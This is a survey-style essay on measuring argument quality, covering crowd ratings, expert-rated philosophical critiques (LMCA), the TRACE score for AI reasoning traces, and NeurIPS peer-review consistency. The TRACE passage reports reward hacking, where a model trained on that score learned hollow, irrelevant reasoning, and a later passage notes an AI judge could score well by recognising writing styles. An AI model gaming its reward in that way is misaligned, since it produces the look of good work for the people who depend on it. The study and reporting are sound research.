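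The researchers turned the votes into scores in two ways. One uses MACE, a statistical model that estimates how trustworthy each worker is and how likely "yes" is to be the right answer. The other is a weighted average. Each worker's weight is their average kappa with other workers, and an argument's score is the total weight of those who voted yes divided by the total weight of all voters. If workers with weights of 0.2 and 0.1 vote yes and one with a weight of 0.1 votes no, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, whereas a plain average would give 0.67. When the weighted and plain averages disagreed about which of two arguments was better, new workers sided with the weighted average 59% of the time. But because the weights depend on agreement, a worker who spots a fallacy that everyone else misses loses influence.

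When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten votes into two random sets of five, the weighted scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.59 for all ten votes, close to the 0.61 that Marcoci and colleagues found for three people grading intelligence reports.

One argument with a perfect score, "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor", gives a reason but no evidence. A misspelled sentence in favour of subsidising student loans scored 0.05. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which describes an earlier IBM dataset, predicted that asking about a speech would reward efficient phrasing and penalise mistakes such as typos. When experts re-rated 100 arguments from the larger dataset, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths differed most in relevance to the issue and in effectiveness.

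### Convincing arguments and good ones

Since the purpose of the friend's speech is to persuade, the votes mainly measure convincingness. An argument is convincing if it wins people over and good if it deserves to. A fallacy told with a moving story can be convincing, and a careful argument can fail because the audience dislikes its conclusion. Convincingness is therefore a proxy for quality, and researchers can check how well it matches other measures of quality. (Contests between advocates, where each side tries to persuade a judge, raise the same problem in a sharper form.)

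Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, compared three experts' ratings with crowd judgments on 736 pairs of arguments. Crowd workers in an earlier study had picked the more convincing argument in each pair, without any guidelines. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.64 for overall quality and 0.59 for cogency. Leaving ties aside, 0.64 means that the experts and the crowd preferred the same argument about 82% of the time. The experts' ratings for effectiveness should have been the best guide to what convinces people, but they matched the crowd's choices no better than the ratings for cogency did.

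The match was closest when one argument was plainly bad. Tau for overall quality was above 0.9 in the few dozen pairs where workers called the losing argument abusive or nonsensical, although the method inflates the figures for small groups. It was 0.65 in the 536 pairs where workers said the winner had more facts or better reasoning. Votes on convincingness may therefore work better for identifying bad arguments than for choosing between two competent ones.

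Both arguments in one pair defended the view that advancing the common good is better than pursuing personal goals. The first listed Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as people honoured for serving the common good, and the second said that it is better to give than to receive. Crowd workers preferred the first, calling it more credible and better thought through. By Johnson and Blair's criteria, though, the list is weak support, because it shows that service can bring honour but not that service is better than pursuing personal goals.

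Wachsmuth and colleagues also had 102 crowd workers rate the 304 arguments on all fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings for each argument. The crowd's average ratings agreed with the experts' much better on appropriateness of language (0.54) than on cogency (0.27). Combining the same ratings with MACE reversed the order, to 0.26 for appropriateness and 0.38 for cogency, so the averages alone don't show that lay judges notice style more readily than logic. Agreement also varied with the choice of workers. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, average ratings for cogency agreed with the experts' at 0.38 in one group and 0.05 in the other.

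### Favouring one's own side

Baron and Hershey's outcome experiments suggested that people might rate reasoning more highly when they like its conclusion. In 1997 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test to measure this. Participants first say how much they agree with opinions on social and political issues. They later read short exchanges in which a fictional speaker defends one of these opinions, a critic objects and the speaker replies. For example, the speaker might oppose the death penalty because courts have convicted innocent people. The critic might answer that DNA evidence now prevents this, and the speaker might reply that many murders leave no DNA. Participants are asked to rate the strength of the final reply, taking the stated facts as true and setting aside their own views.

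The researchers then fit an equation to each participant's ratings:

rating = a + b₁ × (quality of the reply) + b₂ × (participant's prior agreement with the opinion)

A person's score on the test is the coefficient b₁, which is how much their ratings rise with quality when prior agreement stays the same. The coefficient b₂ is how much their ratings rise with prior agreement when quality stays the same.

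The equation requires a number for quality. Stanovich and West had no ground truth, so they used the median rating of eight experts, according to passages from their paper quoted in an online discussion, *How to test rationality?* On one item, the experts' median was 1.5, between "very weak" and "weak", and the participants' average was 1.93. A high score means that someone's ratings follow the experts', which is a sign of good judgement only if the experts are right. The evidence of bias depends less on the experts, because the quality of a reply cannot explain why supporters and opponents of a policy rate that same reply differently.

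Stanovich and West found that participants with higher cognitive ability, and those more willing to consider opposing views, were more sensitive to argument quality. In later studies that measured bias in other ways, they found almost no relation between university students' cognitive ability and their tendency to favour their own side. These findings are compatible because sensitivity to quality (b₁) and bias towards one's own side (b₂) are separate quantities, so a clever person can be more sensitive to quality than most people and just as partisan.

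*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments with political arguments. An argument's fit with a participant's beliefs affected its rating roughly three times as much as its quality did. In the second experiment, whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference. The ratio partly depends on how much better the good arguments were than the bad ones, so it would vary between sets of arguments.

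Some influence of prior belief is reasonable, because a person with strong evidence against a conclusion has reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, even without knowing which. The Argument Evaluation Test's instruction to take the facts as given mostly rules out this defence, but people judging real arguments get no such instruction.

Expertise may help people judge arguments. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which first-year psychology students were worse than psychological scientists at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and detecting fallacies. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate longer philosophical critiques.

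### AI raters and scores for reasoning steps

AI models can rate arguments far more cheaply than people can. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining*, a survey by Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), reports that these models can rival specially trained software at rating whether an argument's premises are sufficient. But an argument's topic and emotional tone affect their ratings, and they still rate fluent arguments with weak logic above less fluent ones with better support.

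In *Are LLMs Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova (2024) took the 304 arguments that the three experts had rated and asked, among other things, whether adding AI judges to human ones would improve agreement. However, models trained on similar text may agree because they share preferences.

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) applies Toulmin's scheme to the step-by-step reasoning that AI models write before answering a question. A small language model labels each sentence with Toulmin's six parts and two further categories, monitoring (checking one's progress) and evaluation (judging the reasoning). A sentence can have several labels or none. When three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67. The small model was best at recognising qualifiers, which have obvious markers such as "probably", and worst at recognising warrants, which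 are often implicit.

The score is a weighted sum of two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over all the sentences. A plain claim gets 1, a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5, and a sentence that only raises a counterargument gets 0. C is based on the order of the sentences:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

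Moving from a warrant to a claim is a good transition, for example, and following one qualifier with another is a bad one.

Kim and Yang tested seven AI models on 39 benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with average TRACE score and −0.15 with the length of the reasoning.

This is weaker support for Toulmin's scheme than the 0.74 suggests, because some of that correlation comes from how Kim and Yang decided which transitions were good and bad. They tried every permutation and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. The averages also obscure how small the differences were within each subject area, where correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

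The difficulty of the questions may explain much of the rest. For each model, the correlation between TRACE score and accuracy across benchmarks was between 0.78 and 0.91, but a model's accuracy varies between benchmarks largely because some are harder than others. If models hedge more on hard questions, TRACE scores will fall along with accuracy even if the reasoning is no worse. Comparing models on the same questions removes this effect. On two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 got 92% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, yet their TRACE scores were 0.581 and 0.582.

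Two of Kim and Yang's examples show that the score can fail to reflect whether reasoning is sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on a chemistry question with a tidy argument built on the false assumption that oxygen reacts faster in acid. GPT-oss-20B scored only 0.42 on a psychiatric case, though its diagnosis was correct. It had hedged and considered other diagnoses, and a sentence that correctly ruled one of them out got a V of 0. Hedging and considering alternatives would both have counted in its favor under the American intelligence directive.

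Accuracy is an imperfect test of reasoning even where answers can be checked. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a finding that, on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 51.8% of solutions with the correct answer contained invalid reasoning. The survey sorts the criteria for judging a step into four groups. A step should fit the information given, follow without error, rest on what earlier steps have established, and help to reach the correct answer. Judges can try to apply the first three to an argument about the death penalty, but the last requires an answer key.

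The correlation with accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust TRACE on conceptual questions. The benchmarks include philosophy, but only questions with an answer key. Kim and Yang also tested whether TRACE could predict which of two answers an AI judge would prefer. It was right 64% of the time in mathematics but only 50% in creative writing, no better than chance.

TRACE did help when Kim and Yang used it to train a small AI model on school mathematics problems. Rewarding the model for correct answers and longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding TRACE to the reward raised it to 84.7%. But when TRACE was the only reward, the model learned to state a claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Also rewarding correct answers reduced these problems, but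 on a conceptual question nobody knows which answers to reward.

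## Philosophical objections rated by experts

IBM's crowd workers voted on arguments of a sentence or two, and their votes mostly measured how convincing an argument sounded. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains harder material, and specialists spent longer judging it. It consists of positions (texts that defend a claim), critiques that argue against them, and ratings of the critiques by people who research conceptual questions. The topics include ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally).

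Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe a version with 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. They adapted 168 of the positions from books and took many others from magazines, blogs, online forums and volunteers' philosophy coursework. AI models wrote about half the critiques. Rating a critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts were short. The researchers wanted to measure how well AI models judge philosophical arguments and eventually to improve them. Both aims depend heavily on whether the human ratings are a sensible standard.

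### Why arguments might be easier to judge than conclusions

The project's central thesis is that people can judge arguments about conceptual questions with less disagreement than they can judge the answers. Cooper and colleagues say this is hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to the history of philosophy. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. For example, utilitarians and their critics can agree that the case of Chuck is an objection worth answering.

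The researchers add that an argument is easier to judge in context, and sometimes one aspect at a time. For example, critics of utilitarianism often use trolley cases, in which saving five people from a runaway trolley means killing one, to argue that consequences aren't all that matters. This objection is more central than the one about infinite amounts of well-being, but harder to make conclusive, because it always depends on intuition. If a defender of utilitarianism has already discussed trolley cases, merely restating them adds little.

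They also hold that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. Their only support for this is that people ordinarily use arguments this way. LMCA can't test the claim, because the raters score critiques and never say what the debate as a whole should conclude. Two philosophers could agree exactly about the strength of every objection to utilitarianism and still disagree about whether those objections outweigh the theory's attractions.

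### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from premises that only describe how things are. One position in LMCA is a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain descriptions. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

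The critique that premise 1 already contains an "ought" is mistaken, because premise 1 only reports an opinion. Someone who thought that nobody had any moral obligations could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. A better critique targets premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to cover Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs, so part of what it means has to be a moral claim, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

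Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The table shows how Emery Cooper, the paper's first author and main rater, scored both critiques, and how Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, scored the bad one.

| Scale | What it measures | Critique of premise 2 (Cooper) | Critique of premise 1 (Cooper) | Critique of premise 1 (Opus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
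| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it is empty or irrelevant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

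Two other raters, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, scored the same critiques and never differed from Cooper by more than 0.2 on any scale.

Centrality and strength have fairly exact definitions. Suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of holding, so the conclusion is 75% likely. Without the first reason, the conclusion would be 50% likely, which is a third lower, so a critique of that reason alone has a centrality of about one third. If the critique halves the chance that the first reason holds, the critique's strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores is meant to be the proportion of the position that the critique refutes.

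The overall score starts from this product. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding, but good writing might raise a middling critique only from 0.5 to 0.6. This avoids a weakness of the American intelligence rubric, where a report with terrible reasoning could get marks for everything else. The critique of premise 1 gets 0 even though it is clear, brief and aimed at the right target.

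Other rules limit the influence of rhetoric and reputation. A critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, or by complaining in general terms that the author hasn't justified their claims. Bad arguments don't cancel good ones, so a critique with one decisive point and nine worthless ones gets full strength but low correctness. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

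Opus 4's high rating was one of its largest errors on the dataset. The model wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, which is why the critique fails. But it then described the premise as smuggling in moral content, called this a well-known fallacy and rated the critique "excellent". Hiding a moral claim in a factual premise is a common fault in arguments of this kind, so the critique looks like many sound ones. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. They found that showing models some worked examples first led to more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these mistakes.

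Even the good critique is open to challenge. A defender of the original argument could say that premise 2 isn't a moral claim in itself, because it would imply nothing about anyone's obligations if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. Whether that reply works depends on what makes a premise "moral", which is a conceptual question. All three raters took a side on that question by giving the critique a strength of 1.

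### Scoring an AI judge against the experts

The simplest way to score an AI judge, averaging the squared differences between its ratings and the experts', rewards hedging. Suppose the experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and a model can pick the right rating 80% of the time. If the model answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, its error falls to 0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² ≈ 0.16, although it is no better at telling the critiques apart. On this measure, only a few of the leading models of 2025 did better than they would have by giving every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3.

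Cooper and colleagues therefore mainly check whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Their weighted pairwise ranking error assigns a loss to each pair of critiques. The loss is 0 if the model gives the higher score to the same critique as the expert does. If the model scores the other critique higher, the loss is the gap between the expert's two scores, and if it scores them equally, the loss is half that gap. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model reverses the first two critiques, so the loss for that pair is 0.5, and it orders the other two pairs correctly, so their losses are 0.

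| Pair | Gap between the expert's scores | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Right | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.3 | Right | 0 |

One of the three pairs is in the wrong order, so the error is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. Random guessing would add half of each gap on average, for an error of 1.6/6 ≈ 0.27. Weighting by gap makes sense because a gap of 0.02 between two critiques is probably noise, so reversing that pair should add little to the error. The researchers average the error over all positions with at least two critiques.

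A second measure uses the other scales and takes account of absolute scores. It adds up the gaps between two raters in the following proportions:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

If the human found the critique too unclear to rate properly, the loss counts only the differences between the ratings for clarity and overall score, each with a weight of 0.5. For the critique of premise 1, Opus 4's loss against Cooper's ratings is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Oesterheld differed from Cooper only on correctness, which he rated 0.2, so his loss is 0.02.

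### How closely the experts agreed

To validate the ratings, the researchers had several people rate the same set of 52 critiques, spread across 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and further in writing. They could change their scores, but were told not to do so merely because others disagreed.

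The researchers treated the average of everyone's final ratings as the best available answer. On the second measure, the distances from that average were:

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Human raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best AI judge of 2025 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the humans, because the average includes each person's final rating but not GPT-5's. Comparing individual raters in pairs is fairer. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Kastner and Nguyen were also clearly closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

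Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. Cooper and colleagues report that three remained.

The first was over the right way to read a text, and the raters went on finding each other's interpretations implausible.

The second objection was to an author's claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose legs the government removed at birth. The critic says it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree when both have always lived with the same constraint. Three raters found this fairly compelling and gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35.

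The third objection was to a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critic argues that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether someone who proposed forced relocation must already have considered this objection and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

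### Causes of disagreement

Most of the large disagreements in the test were more about what the texts meant and how much detail a refutation needs than about philosophy. Some of the positions had no clear main conclusion. One was Oesterheld's own blog post on how people should reason about their place in the world, and raters disagreed about which of several claims it was mainly defending. A critique that refuted one of those claims could be devastating on one reading and minor on another. Vague critiques, especially those by AI models, caused similar trouble. A model's critique would sometimes contain a good point, apparently by accident, followed by a sentence that showed a misunderstanding of it. Raters had to decide how much credit to give the point.

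The dispute over relocation shows what the researchers mean when they call a critique "priced in". If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, replying that policies can also have disadvantages should get no credit, because everyone already knows that. Naming a specific disadvantage may deserve a lot of credit, but only if the author might have overlooked it, and raters have to guess whether that is so. Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to use. For instance, one author argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic replies that choosing the embryo harms nobody, since that child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this reply intuitive, but it rests on a view about harm with well-known problems that the critique leaves out, and the rater has to decide whether to count those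 problems against it.

Strength and centrality are often hard to tell apart. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails some requirement, and the system does fail it, but the requirement is unimportant. The critique could be seen as a successful attack on a minor point (high strength, low centrality) or a failed attack on the whole system (low strength, high centrality). Raters can therefore split the scores differently and still agree about the total damage. On one critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. For this reason, the researchers use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

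Scores in the middle of the scale are also less precise than those near the ends. When two raters gave 0.01 and 0.1, discussion usually turned up a definite reason for the difference, but sometimes there was no reason for a difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Testing the thesis

The best evidence for the thesis comes from a critique whose raters held opposite views about the conclusion but largely agreed on how strong the argument was. Cooper and colleagues mention only one such case. They conclude more generally that rating arguments can reduce subjectivity substantially without eliminating it.

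The word "reduce" implies a comparison that the researchers didn't make. They measured how much the raters disagreed about the critiques, but not about the positions' conclusions. Four of the six raters helped write the paper, and all six know one another's work. They may well agree about many of the conclusions too, which would make their agreement about the arguments less impressive. A stronger test would recruit people with opposed views, such as religious believers and atheists, to rate critiques of arguments for the existence of God. Agreement between them would be hard to explain except by the quality of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues grant that other raters might have produced different results.

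The ratings also rely heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version. Oesterheld rated the second most, with 211. When Cooper has an unusual intuition, the AI models are marked against it. In the missing-legs example, a model that scored the critique 0.70 would have matched two of the four human raters exactly and still been wrong by Cooper's ratings.

Discussion could have produced agreement by wearing raters down or by making them defer to whoever argued best. They were told not to give way to mere disagreement, but this may not have prevented it, because people don't always know why they have changed their minds. But some evidence suggests that conformity wasn't the main cause. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. That is most of the way to the 0.058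 to 0.069 that the raters reached after discussion, so much of her improvement came from a second careful reading. She had scores from the best AI judges available while rechecking, though she thought they helped little. Some of the improvement may also come from changes to the rubric, since she had first rated many of the critiques under earlier versions.

The researchers also hid the source of each critique from the raters, except in an early period, although an AI model's prose was often easy to recognise. When someone revised a rating, the researchers kept the original, so others can see how much discussion changed the ratings. Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the validation test, so she had no reason to take special care over them, but the other raters usually did know.

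These precautions do little about biases that all the raters share. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People tend to judge diverting a trolley towards one person more harshly if they have just read about pushing someone in front of it. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to pause and think about different versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible.

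LMCA's raters usually saw critiques of the same position one after another, so a strong critique could have made the next one look weak. The validation test would not necessarily reveal this, because it used a fixed order of critiques, which may have pushed everyone's scores in the same direction and made a shared bias look like agreement. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied verdicts on cases, and many critiques call for a different skill. What raters have just read might well affect how unfree a person without legs seems to them, but it probably has little effect on whether they notice that premise 1 only reports Aunt Dahlia's opinion. The thesis is therefore most believable for critiques that concern a mistake in reasoning or a misreading. To rate a critique that relies on an intuition, raters have to consult the same intuition that drives the dispute about the conclusion. Under the rubric,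 raters should consider what the average person would find intuitive as well as their own reaction, but that only adds a guess about other people's opinions.

### AI scores and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

In the 2025 paper, whose models are now obsolete, GPT-5 had the lowest weighted ranking error, at 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. A few lightweight models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, but these differences were small compared with the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefits don't extend to philosophy.

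The dataset has since grown. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a release with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The index combines three tests of AI models:

- LMCA has a weight of 60%.
- DTBench has a weight of 20%. It consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has predicted the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with near copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked the answers. A further 130 questions ask which decision theory a model favours, and these do not count towards the index.
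- ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, also has a weight of 20%.

On the index, 0 means a score no better than guessing and 100 means the highest possible score on every test. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Even with full marks on the other two tests, it would have needed 56 on LMCA to reach that total. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. DTBench was close to its limit, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to reach its limit about a year later.

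Newer models have come out since August. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, included LMCA in its preliminary tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* as one of several tests of how training a model to be risk-averse affects its other abilities and behaviour.

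The current LMCA score also differs from the measures in the 2025 paper. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Averaging helps when one expert disagrees with the others, as Cooper did on the critique about missing legs, but most critiques have only one rating. The correlation also pools critiques of different positions, which increases how much a judge can gain by recognizing writing styles. In the 2025 version, AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A judge that had only learned to tell these styles apart would get a respectable correlation without following any of the arguments. An AI judge trained on the ratings could learn to do this.

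Because the human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. If noise is the only obstacle, a maximum correlation of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.85² ≈ 0.72 for the human ratings. This is well above the 0.37 for a single judge of intelligence reports and the 0.59 for ten of IBM's crowd workers. The difference is probably due partly to the many plainly bad critiques, which are easy to rate consistently. A collection of uniformly competent critiques would have a lower ceiling.

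Researchers can use the estimated ceiling to judge when a model has learned to rate critiques as these experts would, but not whether it has become better at philosophy than they are. If a future model found a flaw in the critique of premise 2 that all three raters had missed, and rated the critique lower for it, its LMCA score would fall.

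## The same papers reviewed by two committees

Unlike the LMCA raters, who scored arguments, referees for scientific conferences judge contributions and decide which papers to accept. These decisions matter a great deal in computer science, where conferences review full papers and are often the final place of publication. There is no answer key to check the decisions against, but one conference has twice measured how much they depend on who reviews a paper.

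That conference is NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest in machine learning. Usually three or four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, then recommends accepting or rejecting it.

### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 reviewers did not know that a paper had a second committee, but its authors did, and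 the chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Opposite decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows describe the same disagreements. In 2021 the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers. Dividing by all 882 papers gives 23.0%, but most of those papers were ones that neither committee wanted. The two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, or 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of these went to papers that the other committee rejected, which is 50.6%. In general, if each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers,

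rate of opposite decisions = 2*a* × share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects

With *a* = 0.227, this gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.506 ≈ 0.23. A very selective conference can therefore have a low rate of opposite decisions even if its choices are close to random. NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks and "spotlights". One committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for these and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. The committees differed on 48 papers, or 5.4%, but 89% of their 54 selections were made by only one committee.

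Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. In 2021 the committees agreed on 679 of 882 papers, or 77.0%. By chance, they would both have accepted 0.234 × 0.221 = 5.2% and both rejected 0.766 × 0.779 = 59.7%, for 64.9% in total:

κ = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.33. The 2021 figure may slightly overstate agreement, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, before any committee decision. Without those 118, the rate of opposite decisions rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31. A bias in the other direction is also possible, since some authors responded only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found just 50 papers where this happened, and only two of them were accepted.

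The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. These correlations directly estimate the reliability of a committee's average score, which is about as high as that of ten votes from IBM's crowd workers or three grades on an intelligence report.

### Whether the scores predicted citations

Even committees that agreed perfectly could choose badly. To find out whether the 2014 scores had measured anything lasting, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations each paper had by 2021. They used the logarithm of that number so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the results.

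For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The crowd workers who judged short arguments similarly agreed with experts most closely when one argument was plainly bad. But the reviewers also made some large mistakes about rejected papers. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

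Some of the contrast may come from how the papers were selected. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation between scores and citations. A paper with a middling score also needed some other strength to be accepted, and whatever persuaded the committee may also have attracted citations.

The reviewers' answers to two other questions predicted citations slightly better. Among accepted papers, citations had a correlation of 0.16 with whether reviewers thought the paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 with how confident reviewers were in their own assessment. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which later readers are also more likely to cite.

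Citations are a doubtful check on reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations do not measure a paper's use in industry or its influence on public policy. A paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers than an equally good paper on a neglected one, and researchers also cite work to criticise it. Acceptance brings a paper readers, so the committee's decision may itself cause some of its citations. Above all, citations come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates an idea, as physicists once overrated the ether, the error will affect both the review scores and the citations.

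### How co-authors rank their own papers

If papers have a true order of merit, the people who wrote them should have a good idea of it. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues describe a survey in which authors with several submissions to the 2021 conference ranked them by scientific contribution before the reviews came out. The researchers promised that nobody would see the answers during reviewing, so authors had little to gain by exaggerating.

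When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, without ties, they disagreed 32% of the time about which was better. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or even impossible. Many statistical models of peer review assume that each paper has a true quality, which reviewers' scores measure with some error. The survey gives some reason to doubt that assumption, but the 32% disagreement rate between co-authors is compatible with it. If one paper in each pair really is better, and each co-author independently identifies it 80% of the time, they will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Co-authors also have their own reasons to favour a paper, such as having done most of the work on it, and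 many pairs may have been close in merit.

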